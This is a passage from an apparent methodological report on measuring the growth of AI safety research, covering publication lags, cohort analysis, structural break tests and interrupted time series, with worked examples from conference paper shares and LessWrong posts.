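Some papers are older than their conference's submission deadline because they were first submitted elsewhere. In 2024, ICLR announced its decisions 17 days before ICML's deadline, and ICML announced its decisions three weeks before NeurIPS's. A paper first submitted to ICLR in September 2023 and eventually accepted at NeurIPS was presented more than 14 months after that first submission, but it still counts as a 2024 paper.

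Deadlines also change, so an analyst should look up the dates for each year. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set the deadline at May 6, 16 days earlier than in 2024. NeurIPS lets authors post preprints before review, so if they post when they submit, a preprint series runs about six months ahead of the conference series.

Even the publication year of a journal article can be uncertain. *Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research* (2026) took 74,741 articles dated January to April from one database and excluded 21% because their publication years didn't match those in another. An article that appears online in December and in print in January can be assigned to either year.

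### Adding the steps together

A simple model treats each year's output as a weighted sum of earlier inputs:

y(t) = Σ w(k) · x(t − k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …, K

Here y(t) is the output in year t, such as the number of papers, and x(t − k) is the input k years earlier, such as the number of projects that funders decided to support. The weight w(k) is the number of papers that one such project produces k years after the decision. K is the longest lag the analyst allows. The weights add up to the total number of papers a project produces.

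The weights depend on how long each step takes. In the example below, the average times roughly match the documented ones. The three months for an award fall between the LTFF's and SFF's times, and the nine months for research cover a MATS program plus a six-month extension. The last step includes an average wait of two months for the next conference deadline, plus about six months from the deadline to the conference. The standard deviations, which measure how far individual times typically lie from the average, are invented.

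| Step | Average | Standard deviation | Variance (its square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to award | 3 months | 2 months | 4 |
| Award to hire | 6 months | 4 months | 16 |
| Hire to finished research | 9 months | 5 months | 25 |
| Finished research to presentation | 8 months | 2 months | 4 |
| Whole chain | 26 months | 7 months | 49 |

The average lags add up to 26 months whether or not the steps are independent. The variances add only if the steps are independent, meaning that a delay in one makes a delay in another no more likely. In that case the total variance is 49, so the standard deviation is 7 months. Adding the standard deviations instead would give 13 months, which is too high because quick steps often offset slow ones. But if a late award makes a team hire late and then miss a deadline, the delays are correlated and the standard deviation of the total is more than 7 months.

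The median times for the stages of a project don't necessarily add up to the median time for the whole project. For one group of medical papers, the medians for planning, research, writing and publication add up to 14 months, but the median for the whole project was 18 months. A few very slow steps, each in a different project, can cause this difference.

Now suppose that funders support 120 projects a year and double this to 240 on January 1, 2022. Each project eventually produces one paper, and the lags follow a bell curve with an average of 26 months and a standard deviation of 7. Almost no papers then appear in the same calendar year as the decision. About 15% appear one year later, 54% two years later, 29% three years later and 2% four years later. The number of papers in 2024 is:

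0.15 × 240 + 0.54 × 240 + 0.29 × 120 + 0.02 × 120 ≈ 203

| Year | Projects funded | Papers | Growth in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 120 | 120 | – |
| 2022 | 240 | 120 | 0% |
| 2023 | 240 | 138 | 15% |
| 2024 | 240 | 203 | 47% |
| 2025 | 240 | 238 | 17% |
| 2026 | 240 | 240 | 1% |

Funding doubles in one day, but the number of papers rises over four years and grows fastest two years after the change. An analyst who looked for the cause just before the steepest growth would search in 2023, when funding didn't change.

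The model assumes that the weights stay the same over time and that twice as many projects produce twice as many papers. Neither is certain in a growing field. Funders can become slower when applications pile up, as the LTFF did, and a shift toward new organizations adds hiring time. Seven or eight yearly observations are too few to estimate five separate weights reliably, so it is safer to take the shape of the lags from documented durations and estimate only the total number of papers per project.

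### Tracing grants and following cohorts

The most direct way to measure a lag is to trace individual papers back to their grants. Ihli (2016), in *Acknowledgement Lag and Impact*, used the term "acknowledgement lag" for the time between a grant and a paper that credits it. An analyst could measure this lag for safety papers that acknowledge Open Philanthropy by finding each grant in the funder's database. But a paper may acknowledge a funder without naming the grant, and an organization with several grants may have paid for the work from all of them.

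Automatic links between grants and papers miss many publications. In *Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research*, only about 42% of a set of NIH-funded articles carried the NIH's identifier in Crossref, a database of publication records. PubMed, the main index of medical papers, adds its funding labels gradually, so a recent grant may seem to have produced fewer papers than it did.

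Measuring lags backward from papers also makes them look too short in a growing field. Recent grants outnumber older ones, so quick projects are overrepresented among the papers of any one year. In the example, if the number of projects grows 40% a year, this method gives an average lag of 24 months instead of the true 26.

Cohort studies avoid this problem by following every grant awarded in a given period, as Riley and Qian did. These studies also include projects that never lead to a paper. In the study by Riley and colleagues, 2.4% of grants had produced no paper after five years.

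### Unfinished cases

Recent projects haven't had time to produce their slower papers, so averaging the lags of only the papers that have already appeared will make these projects seem faster than older ones. Suppose a third of all papers take one year, a third take two and a third take three, so the true average lag is two years. For projects that started two years ago, only the one-year and two-year papers have appeared, and their average lag is 1.5 years.

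Recent cohorts can also look less productive. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* records how many fellows have published since taking part. It lists some fellows of each cohort separately, apparently those who stayed for the extension. The table puts the two groups together:

| Cohort | Fellows | Fellows who have published | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 57 | 76% |
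| Winter 2024–25 | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 87 | 12 | 14% |

MATS points out that its latest group had had only about six months to publish, while the summer 2024 group had had about two years, so the figures don't show that fellows stopped publishing. The figure for summer 2025 was probably still rising too. In the 2025 survey, about 36% of respondents from that cohort had published, and the later count gives 59%. The survey mostly reached engaged alumni, so the true share in 2025 may have been below 36%.

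One remedy is to leave out recent projects. *On predicting research grants productivity* (2021) included only Brazilian grants that had ended at least three years earlier. But doing this for AI safety would remove the years when the field grew most. Another remedy is to compare all cohorts after the same amount of time, for instance by counting only papers that appeared within six months of each program's end.

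The Kaplan–Meier method makes better use of unfinished cases. For each period, it calculates the share of projects still without a paper that publish one, using only projects that the analyst could observe for that whole period. Take 60 projects that started two years ago and 40 that started one year ago. In their first year, 20 of the 100 publish and 80% remain unpublished. Only the older group has a second year of data. Of its 48 projects still without a paper, 24 publish in that year, so half remain unpublished:

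share unpublished after two years = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

An estimated 60% of projects are published within two years. Dividing the 44 published projects by all 100 would give 44%. The method assumes that newer projects will be published on the same schedule as older ones, which may be false if the kind of work has changed.

By November 2015, 80% of the Italian drug studies funded in 2005 had led to a publication, compared with 42% of those funded in 2007. But *Italian program for independent research on drugs* found no significant difference between the funding years after allowing for the later studies' shorter follow-up.

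### Why two rising series seem to match at any lag

An analyst who has no records linking grants to papers may try to estimate the lag by cross-correlation. This means shifting the funding series forward by zero, one, two or more years, calculating its correlation with the paper series each time, and taking the shift with the highest correlation as the lag.

The method fails when both series have a strong trend. If money grows 40% a year and papers grow 60% a year, both are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and the correlation between them is exactly 1 at every lag, even if the two are unrelated.

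Removing the trends leaves the ups and downs, which can reveal the lag. The simplest way to remove them is to compare growth rates instead of levels. Suppose that over eight years, money grows 20% a year except for 80% in year 2 and 60% in year 5, while papers grow 30% a year except for 60% in year 4 and 50% in year 7. Papers therefore respond two years after the money.

| Lag tried | Correlation of levels (logarithmic scale) | Correlation of growth rates |
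|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.98 | −0.32 |
| 1 year | 0.98 | −0.38 |
| 2 years | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 0.97 | −0.63 |

Every lag appears to fit almost perfectly when the series are compared in levels, but only the correct lag does when they are compared in growth rates. The lag can be found in this example only because funding was unusual in two years, and real data are far less tidy.

McAleese's smoothed funding series and the narrow count of safety papers at the three leading conferences have the same problem as the levels in the table. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation is 0.98 at a lag of one year, 0.87 at two, 0.91 at three and 0.84 at four. The highest correlation suggests a lag of one year, less than half the 26 months in the example chain, but it is based on only five pairs of figures. Growth rates don't help much here, because the funding series is smoothed and a few large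 grants dominate the unsmoothed version.

Even a clear peak in the correlation after removing the trends doesn't prove that money produced the papers. If a new AI model prompted existing researchers to write papers within a year and donors to make grants within two, the papers would come first. If donors reacted faster than researchers, the money would come first. In both cases, the lag at the peak would measure the difference between the two groups' reaction times.

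### What the order of events can rule out

A grant can't have paid for research that was finished before the money arrived. To rule out a grant as a cause, an analyst should use the shortest plausible lag instead of the average, because a few teams can work very fast.

Open Philanthropy's $40 million call opened in February 2025. By then, authors had submitted all the papers presented at the three conferences in 2024 and those presented in 2025, except the NeurIPS papers due that spring. The call therefore can't have paid for the jump in 2024, and it can have paid for very little of the growth in 2025 because the NeurIPS deadline came so soon. Existing teams could have finished projects with the new money by January 28, 2026, the deadline in ICML's *2026 Meeting Dates*. New hires would have needed longer. If hiring takes six months and research nine, most of their papers will appear at conferences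 in 2027.

Expected funding is harder to rule out. Researchers may start a project because they are fairly sure that a grant will come, or because early results will strengthen their application. A public call can also draw people to a topic before the funder awards anything. In the NIH data, nearly 16,000 papers, or 3.5% of those linked to a grant, came out before the project started. Riley and colleagues suspected that researchers had credited grants that contributed little to the work, but some of these papers may be early results from projects that researchers expected to be funded. An analyst can test for this by comparing when the papers were finished with when researchers first learned that funding was likely, such as the date a call was published. Papers finished before that date can't be a response to the expected funding.

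Research can also lead to funding. A funder may expand its grants because earlier papers convinced it that useful work was possible, and those grants may then pay for more papers.

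## Telling a continued trend from a structural break

The share of papers about AI safety, narrowly defined, at the three leading machine learning conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. Given the submission deadlines, ChatGPT could have caused that rise. But the share had been growing since 2019, so some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. Before looking for a cause, an analyst has to estimate how much the share would have risen if the earlier trend had continued.

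### Why growth always seems to have started recently

A field that grows 40% a year was 51% of its present size two years ago (1 ÷ 1.4² ≈ 0.51), so almost half of it is less than two years old. This is true in every year, so someone looking at such a field in 2015 would have said it took off around 2013, and someone looking in 2025 would say 2023.

A logarithmic scale removes the illusion, so the simplest model of a continued trend is a straight line on that scale:

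ln(share in year t) = a + b × t + error

Here e^b is the yearly growth factor. A level shift adds a constant c to the log of the share from some date on, which multiplies the share by e^c without changing its growth rate. A slope change alters b.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

The Chow test, from 1960, compares one line through the whole series with two separate lines, one before the proposed date and one after it:

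F = [(S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [S₂ ÷ (n − 2k)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two lines, k is the number of parameters per line (two, for level and slope) and n is the number of observations. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

One or two observations after the date are too few to fit a second line. The Chow forecast test (Zivot 2003, *Lectures on Structural Change*) instead fits a line to the earlier observations and checks how far the later ones fall from its predictions.

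Both tests assume that the analyst chose the date without looking at the series, for example by adding a documented lag to the date of a model release. Even then, a significant result may come from a change at a different date, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*.

### Why searching for the date needs a stricter threshold

If nobody knows the break date in advance, the analyst can compute F at every plausible date and take the largest value, called sup-F. The usual threshold is then too low, because testing many dates makes a false alarm more likely. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and five independent tests would have a 23% chance of at least one. Tests at neighboring dates use mostly the same data, so the real figure is lower than 23% but still well above 5%.

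Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how high the threshold has to be. In the corrected table in Andrews (2003), the 5% threshold for one parameter is 3.79 if the date is fixed at the middle of the series, 8.68 if the analyst searches the middle 70%, and 9.71 if the analyst searches the middle 90%. Analysts usually leave out the first and last 15% because a line fitted to a handful of points is unreliable. As a result, the test can hardly detect a break in the latest data, which is often the break people care about.

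The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. Their procedure tests no break against one or more, then one against two, and so on until a test finds no further break. Each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall recommend a 1% significance threshold for each when looking for up to five breaks. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, favor checking whether there is any break at all by testing no break against an unknown number of breaks up to a maximum.

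The published thresholds hold for long series. Even about 200 quarters may not be enough, as a lecture by Hansen (2012), *Structural Breaks*, illustrates with American economic growth from 1960 to 2011. A search for a break in a model with seven parameters gave p = 0.008 with the published thresholds, but p = 0.106 with a bootstrap, which simulates a threshold from the data. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no break.)

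To run the bootstrap, the analyst fits the model without a break, randomly flips the signs of its errors, and adds them back to the fitted values to make an artificial series with no break. Searching several hundred such series for a break shows how large sup-F gets by chance. Boldea and Hall recommend the bootstrap even when published thresholds are available, and Antoshin, Berg and Souto (2008), in *Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples*, propose simulating thresholds for the exact length of the series. A short series also limits how many breaks are worth looking for. A Chinese study of tuberculosis rates, *Trends and impact of government prevention policies on pulmonary tuberculosis notification*, allowed at most one break for a series of 7 to 11 yearly observations.

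### Did the share of safety papers break its trend in 2024?

The conference series has eight yearly observations. A line fitted to the logarithms of the shares for 2019 to 2023 has a slope of 0.335, which corresponds to growth of 40% a year. The table extends that line to 2026.

| Year | Actual share | Trend from 2019–2023 | Actual ÷ trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.33% | 0.38% | 0.87 |
| 2020 | 0.71% | 0.53% | 1.33 |
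| 2021 | 0.66% | 0.74% | 0.89 |
| 2022 | 0.96% | 1.04% | 0.92 |
| 2023 | 1.53% | 1.46% | 1.05 |
| 2024 | 4.15% | 2.03% | 2.04 |
| 2025 | 6.07% | 2.84% | 2.14 |
| 2026 | 8.34% | 3.97% | 2.10 |

The trend predicts 2.0% for 2024, and the actual share was twice that. Whether the gap is surprising depends on the prediction interval, the range in which a new observation should fall 95% of the time if the trend continues. On the log scale its half-width is:

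3.18 × 0.201 × √(1 + 1/5 + 3²/10) = 0.93

The typical error around the line is 0.201. Five observations minus two parameters leave three degrees of freedom, so the 95% multiplier is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96. The terms under the root account for the scatter of the new observation, uncertainty in the line's height and uncertainty in its slope. The slope term is large because 2024 is three years from the middle of the fitted period. Since e^0.93 is about 2.5, the interval runs from 2.03% ÷ 2.5 to 2.03% × 2.5, or 0.8% to 5.1%.

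The actual 4.2% lies inside the range predicted from the old trend (p = 0.09), so by this test the trend could have continued. But the test is weak, because it would have missed any jump smaller than about 2.5-fold.

Fitting a level shift to all eight years gives a different answer. The shift multiplies the share by 2.07 from 2024 on (95% interval 1.2 to 3.6), while the growth factor stays at 1.40. The t-statistic for the shift is 3.41 on five degrees of freedom (p = 0.019).

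The two tests give the same estimate of the jump's size and differ only in precision. The prediction interval uses one observation after the change, while the level shift uses three, all a little more than twice as high as the old trend line. Because these three observations fit a parallel line almost perfectly, they add almost nothing to the total error, and the estimated typical error falls from 0.201 to 0.157. The extra degrees of freedom also lower the 95% multiplier from 3.18 to 2.57. This added precision depends on the assumption that growth continued at the old rate after the jump.

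The full Chow test also allows the slope to change, and for a break at 2024 it gives F = 4.7 and p = 0.09. The growth factor is 1.40 before the break and 1.42 after it, so the test uses one of its few degrees of freedom to estimate a slope change that is close to zero.

The p-value of 0.019 also treats 2024 as a date fixed in advance, when most people would pick it because the jump is visible. Searching every date that leaves at least two years on each side gives:

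| First year of the new level | Estimated shift | F |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.54 times | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 0.69 times | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 1.22 times | 0.2 |
| 2024 | 2.07 times | 11.6 |
| 2025 | 1.27 times | 0.5 |

The largest value, 11.6, is above Andrews' threshold of 8.68, but that threshold applies to long series and to explanatory variables without a trend. A safer correction for eight observations is to multiply the p-value by the number of dates tried, which gives 0.019 × 5 = 0.095. This somewhat overcorrects because the tests overlap. After the correction, the level shift is about as convincing as the prediction test, and neither is significant at the usual 5% level.

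The second-best fit is a fall of almost half in 2021, combined with growth of 74% a year. Few people would believe this result, which relies heavily on the first two years, when there were 9 and 26 safety papers. It shows how easily a search through eight observations can produce a fairly high F-statistic.

### A smooth curve as a rival

A break test compares a straight line with a line that has a break, so it can also reject the straight line when growth speeds up gradually. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that with enough data a break test will always find a break in a series that accelerates smoothly, even though nothing happened at the date the test reports.

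To check for this in the conference data, an analyst can add a squared term to the line, which lets the growth rate rise steadily. When the curve is fitted to all eight years, its annual growth factor rises from 1.40 between 2019 and 2020 to 1.82 between 2025 and 2026. The curve puts the 2024 share at 3.1%, and the squared term is far from significant (p = 0.32).

A stricter comparison fits each model only to the years up to 2024 and checks its predictions for the next two:

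| Model | Squared error, all eight years | Prediction for 2025 | Prediction for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 0.41 | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| Smooth acceleration | 0.33 | 8.0% | 20.0% |
| Level shift in 2024 | 0.12 | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Actual share | – | 6.1% | 8.3% |

The level shift predicts both years within about 5%. The accelerating curve overshoots badly because it extrapolates the jump into even faster growth. This is better evidence for a level shift than the earlier p-values, because someone working at the end of 2024, before the later figures existed, could have chosen the same break date. But there are only two observations, and a curve that bends less sharply would have predicted them better.

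Scores that penalize extra parameters give conflicting results. The level shift scores 5.5 points better than the straight line on BIC, even with the date of the shift counted as a parameter. But the straight line scores better on AICc, which adds a heavy penalty for extra parameters when the series is short.

AI progress, a proposed cause of the field's growth, poses the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected lines to the 17 record scores on an index that merges many benchmarks. Progress rose from about 8 points a year to 15, with the best-fitting break in April 2024. But it compared the break only with a straight line. A follow-up, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested how well eight kinds of trend predicted later data on four measures. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at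 length before answering) and other models did best, but several smooth curves did nearly as well. On the fourth, a single straight line fitted best. Acceleration is therefore well supported on the first three measures, though its shape and exact date remain uncertain.

### Small counts in the early years

The tests above treat every year as equally noisy, but chance alone shifts a count of n papers by about 1/√n of its size. That is 33% for the 9 papers of 2019, 10% for the 101 papers of 2023 and 5% for the 370 papers of 2024. On average, this chance variation is large enough to explain all the scatter in the early years.

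Weighting each year by its count leaves the prediction for 2024 at 2.0% but narrows the interval to 1.2–3.3%. The actual share is then clearly outside the interval (p = 0.02). However, this calculation assumes that all random variation shrinks as counts grow. Variation from changing research fashions and classifier errors doesn't, and five observations are too few to measure it separately.

A handful of papers can also reverse the conclusion. Adding five safety papers to 2019 flattens the unweighted trend and gives it a 2024 interval of 0.8% to 3.6%, which excludes 4.2%. Anyone testing this series should therefore check by hand the 2019 papers that were nearly classified as safety, and repeat the test without the first year.

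### When one year's deviation carries over to the next

The tests also assume that a year above the trend makes the next year no more likely to be above it. This is doubtful in a research field, where a popular paper in one year leads to others the next and new doctoral students stay for several years. Such carry-over is called autocorrelation. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.5, eight observations carry about as much information about an average as 2.7 independent ones (8 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5)).

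Autocorrelation raises the threshold that a test statistic must pass to show a break. In Vera-Valdés's temperature data, it raised the 5% threshold for the test of acceleration from 1.96 to between 2.5 and 2.6. He estimated the autocorrelation from 672 monthly observations, but eight yearly observations are too few to estimate it.

In the extreme case, a random walk, a deviation never fades. The share grows by a random factor each year from its previous level, so one year of unusually high growth raises all later values, just as a level shift would. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) counts tests that distinguish such series from broken trends among the field's major advances, but these tests need much longer series than this one.

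Under a random walk, growth in 2024 should be compared with growth in earlier years. The share changed by factors of 2.1, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.6 up to 2023, and then by 2.7 in 2024. Because there are only four earlier factors and they vary widely, the 2024 factor has a p-value of 0.20, and the prediction interval for the 2024 share widens to between 0.7% and 7.5%.

### The latest year and repeated tests

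The 2026 count lacks NeurIPS, so plotting it as a full year would show growth in the number of safety papers falling from a factor of 2.0 in 2025 to 1.3, which could be mistaken for a slowdown. The omission affects the share of safety papers much less. But NeurIPS papers are due last, so if the share is rising within the year, leaving them out makes it slightly too low. Dropping 2026 altogether leaves the estimated level shift at 2.07 and raises its p-value from 0.019 to 0.038.

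Repeating a test whenever new data arrive raises the chance of a false positive, just as searching through dates does. Vera-Valdés tested for faster warming in 432 overlapping periods, each a month longer than the one before. In one temperature dataset, the ordinary test first gave a significant result in March 2016, but the test corrected for repetition did not do so until September 2023. An analyst who retests the safety series after every conference needs a similar correction. The first significant result also comes later than the change itself, because enough evidence takes time to accumulate.

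### How the choice of measure can create or remove a break

The choice between a linear and a log scale affects the result most. A straight line fitted to the unlogged shares for 2019 to 2023 predicts 1.6% for 2024, with an interval of 0.8% to 2.4%. The actual share, 4.2%, is far outside that interval (p = 0.002). Much of this apparent break arises because steady percentage growth adds more each year. Conversely, straight-line growth, like McAleese's fit for non-technical staff, flattens on a log scale, so a break test could show a slowdown even though the yearly increase has not changed.

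A share can't keep growing at a constant rate. At 1.4 times a year, 8.3% would pass 100% in less than eight years, so the line on a log scale must bend at some point even if researchers' interest keeps growing.

Counts and shares can also disagree if the conferences suddenly accept more papers, but here they give similar results. The number of safety papers grew by a factor of 1.7 a year up to 2023. That trend predicts 166 papers for 2024, with an interval of 55 to 495, and the actual number was 370. The count was 2.2 times its trend, while the share was 2.0 times its trend because the conferences grew somewhat faster than usual that year.

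A break in one measure may not appear in another measure of the same activity. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments. Progress sped up in December 2025, from doubling every 14 months to doubling every 3, when measured by how much computing the models needed to match a human expert. Final scores from the same runs showed no acceleration.

### Reporting a break

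A report should state when the analyst chose the break date and how many dates, series and model forms they tried. If they chose the date after looking at the chart, they should adjust the p-value to account for that search.

The date of a break should be given as a range, and the range can depend heavily on the method. In Hansen's example, a possible break in American growth, the best estimate was late 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, and another, designed for small breaks, gave 1981 to 2011. He recommends calculating both. Epoch AI's break of April 2024 has a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, so any claim that AI progress sped up before or after some other event has to allow for those 17 months. In the conference data, a jump "in 2024" covers submission deadlines spread over eight months. Counting each conference separately would give 23 observations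 instead of eight and could narrow the range, although the three conferences share many authors and are not independent.

The report should show a single trend, a level shift, a slope change and at least one smooth curve side by side, whichever is preferred, with each model's fit and its predictions for data not used in fitting. For the conference papers, the level shift is the best description so far. The share roughly doubled relative to its trend and then went back to growing about 40% a year.

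Finally, the report should list the explanations that the data can't separate. Eight yearly figures aren't enough to distinguish an overnight jump from a rise spread over many months, or a lasting change from an unusually good year whose effects carried over. They also don't show whether researchers changed their work or only how they described it in their abstracts.

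## Estimating the effect of one dated event with an interrupted time series

An interrupted time series estimates how much growth a particular event, such as a model release or a large gift, added. The analyst fixes the event's date and the expected lag, fits a trend to the earlier observations, extends that trend past the event, and measures how far the later observations lie from it. The extended trend is an estimate of what would have happened without the event.

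Most guidance on this design comes from public health. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) uses Italy's ban on smoking in public places as its example. After the ban took effect on January 10, 2005, hospital admissions for heart attacks and related emergencies fell 11% below the level that the earlier trend predicted (95% interval 7.5% to 13.6%). The ban suits the design unusually well because it began on a single day, earlier research suggested that the risk from smoke falls quickly once exposure ends, and the data covered 59 months with at least 600 admissions in each. Events in AI safety rarely have all these advantages.

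### Decisions to make before looking at the data

The analyst first needs a date that clearly separates "before" from "after". A model release has one, but a grant has separate dates for its announcement, award and payment, and a training program may expand over a year. If the change was gradual, the analyst can treat the transition months as a separate period.

The analyst next chooses the lag between the event and its effect. According to Lopez Bernal and colleagues, the design works best when the outcome responds quickly or after a clearly defined delay. Heart attacks meet this condition but lung cancer doesn't, because the time from exposure to disease varies so much. For lung cancer they suggest studying an earlier step, such as how many people smoke. Forum posts and program applications probably meet the condition better than conference papers do. In the earlier example of a funding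 chain, a sudden doubling of funded projects took four years to fully affect the number of papers. An analyst studying the effect of a gift would therefore do better to count the people its recipients hired than the papers they published.

The analyst also has to predict the shape of the effect. An event can cause a level shift, a slope change or both, and the change can be delayed or temporary. A provocative essay might produce a burst of posts that fades within weeks. A new training program should add writers gradually as each cohort finishes. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise against choosing whichever shape fits the data best, because this makes it easier to mistake chance fluctuations for an effect.

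### The regression, worked on an invented series

The standard model is:

y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t)

Here y(t) is the value in month t, and T is the first month in which the event should have an effect (the event's date plus the lag). D(t) is 0 before month T and 1 from then on, so the last two terms are zero before month T.

Take an invented forum on which people publish 41, 40, 45, 47, 46 and 51 posts about AI safety in months 1 to 6. An event happens at the start of month 7, and the next six months bring 69, 68, 70, 79, 80 and 81 posts. Ordinary least squares, which minimizes the squared errors, gives these estimates for T = 7:

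| Term | Meaning | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Height of the earlier trend line at month 0 | 38 | 33 to 43 |
| b | Posts added per month before the event | 2 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| c | Level shift in month T | 15 | 9 to 21 |
| d | Change in the monthly increase after the event | 1 | −0.7 to 2.7 |

The earlier trend predicts 38 + 2 × 7 = 52 posts for month 7, and the line through the later months gives 67. The gap of 15 is the level shift. The gap then widens by one post a month and reaches 20 in month 12, for a total of 105 extra posts over the six months. The level shift is clear, but the interval for the slope change includes zero.

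A simple comparison of averages would exaggerate the effect. The forum averaged 45 posts a month before the event and 74.5 afterward, but the earlier trend accounts for 12 of the 29.5 additional posts.

The estimate becomes less certain further from the event. The interval runs from 9 to 21 extra posts for month 7 and from 9 to 31 for month 12, because a small error in the pre-event slope throws the projection off by more each month.

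Subtracting T in the last term is easy to forget. The equation in the 2016 tutorial used t alone, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) warned in a corrigendum to the tutorial that people could misinterpret the estimates as a result. In the invented series, using t alone gives c = 8 instead of 15. The fitted lines are the same, but c now measures the gap between them at month 0, long before the event.

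A smaller version of this error arises when analysts count time from the last period before the event. In *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series*, nickchk simulated a 10-point jump in American unemployment at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The regression gave 10.7 points because it extended the steep curve after the jump back by one month. nickchk suggests subtracting the predicted value for the last period before the event from the predicted value for the first period after it. But in a growing field, that difference includes ordinary growth. For the invented forum, the difference is 67 − 50 = 17 posts, 2 of which would have come anyway. Setting T to the first affected month and reading off c avoids both problems.

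If a series grows by a steady percentage, the analyst should use the logarithm of y. The level-shift model fitted earlier to the share of safety papers at the three leading conferences is this model with yearly data and d set to zero.

### How many observations the design needs

Researchers have not agreed on a minimum number of observations for an interrupted time series, as *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* (2025) notes. Published rules of thumb range from 3 to 12 on each side of the event. The number needed depends on how large the effect is, how much the series fluctuates and how strongly each observation is correlated with the next.

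Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, tested the common methods on simulated series of 6 to 100 observations, with 10,000 series for each of 800 scenarios. On average, every method estimated the level shift and slope change correctly. But all underestimated autocorrelation in short series, so their 95% intervals were usually too narrow. Turner and colleagues recommend at least 24 observations, though even with 24, only one method gave intervals of about the right width.

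Testing for autocorrelation first doesn't solve this problem. With 48 observations and a mild autocorrelation of 0.2, the most common test detected it in only 7% of the simulated series. With fewer than 12 observations, the test never detected autocorrelation, however strong it was. For series that short, Turner and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares without any correction, because the corrections made the intervals even less reliable.

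Whether a result looks significant can depend on the statistical method. Turner and colleagues reanalyzed a hospital's infection rates for the 10 months before and 24 months after it began cleaning rooms with bleach. The p-value for the immediate drop ranged from 0.002 to 0.095 across methods.

Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, found that series with 10 observations gave unreliable results and urged caution with fewer than 20. With 20 observations, an autocorrelation of 0.5 and random scatter of only 10% of the starting level, a level shift had to be at least 30% for the analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With twice as much scatter, the shift would have to be about 60%. Linden also found that in short series a level shift is usually easier to detect than a slope change.

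Before 2024, the share of safety papers varied around its trend by about 20%. The table shows how large an estimated jump would have to be, with that much variation, to be significant at the 5% level in the full model. It assumes no autocorrelation, so the jump would probably have to be larger in practice.

| Observations before and after the event | Smallest significant jump |
|---|---|
| 5 and 3 (the conference series) | 2.2 times |
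| 5 and 5 | 1.9 times |
| 12 and 12 | 1.4 times |
| 25 and 25 | 1.3 times |

A yearly series on AI safety can therefore reveal only very large effects. To have 24 yearly observations by 2026, it would have to start in 2003, when only a handful of people worked on the problem. A gift or a book may have raised growth by half even if an analysis of eight or ten years finds no significant effect.

van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, argue that a few time points can be enough if each one summarizes many people. They simulated school test scores around a lockdown. With eight tests and 500 pupils, the design reliably detected a drop equal to 30% of the usual progress between tests. But averaging over pupils works because most of the scatter comes from differences between individual pupils. A research fashion or a change in reviewing affects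 many safety papers at once, so a year with 370 papers still counts as one observation of the trend. Surveys are closer to the school example, though a larger sample doesn't correct for changes in who responds.

Monthly data, such as counts of forum posts or preprints, are the most practical way to get enough observations. Finer intervals help less than the larger number of observations suggests. Ten months of weekly counts give about 43 observations, but they still cover only ten months of the trends before and after the event, and counts from neighboring weeks tend to be more alike than counts from neighboring months.

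### AI posts on LessWrong after April 2022

Even a long series can't rule out that something else changed at the same time as the event. A comparison series helps. For example, if a redesign brings more people to a forum, posts on most topics should increase.

LessWrong's data for 2022 are an example. According to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, none of the site's main topics made up more than 30% of posts during 2021. In April 2022 the monthly number of AI posts jumped, while posts on rationality and most other main topics stayed about level. This makes a general rise in site activity, such as more visitors or easier posting, a less likely explanation.

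A general rise in activity could still have contributed if some authors switched topics at the same time. Suppose a forum has 50 posts a month on AI and 100 on other topics. A rise of a fifth would bring these to 60 and 120, but some authors also switch to AI, which moves 20 posts a month from the other topics. The forum now has 80 AI posts and 100 others, so the comparison series is unchanged even though a third of the 30 additional AI posts come from the general rise. An analyst could check for this by following individual authors to see how many of the new AI posts came from people who used to write about something else.

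The post's author suggests several causes. In April, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy, which was deeply pessimistic about humanity's chances. *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for that pessimism, followed a little later. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out at about the same time as the first essay. Recruitment programs, including the one now called MATS, were also starting to bring in full-time researchers.

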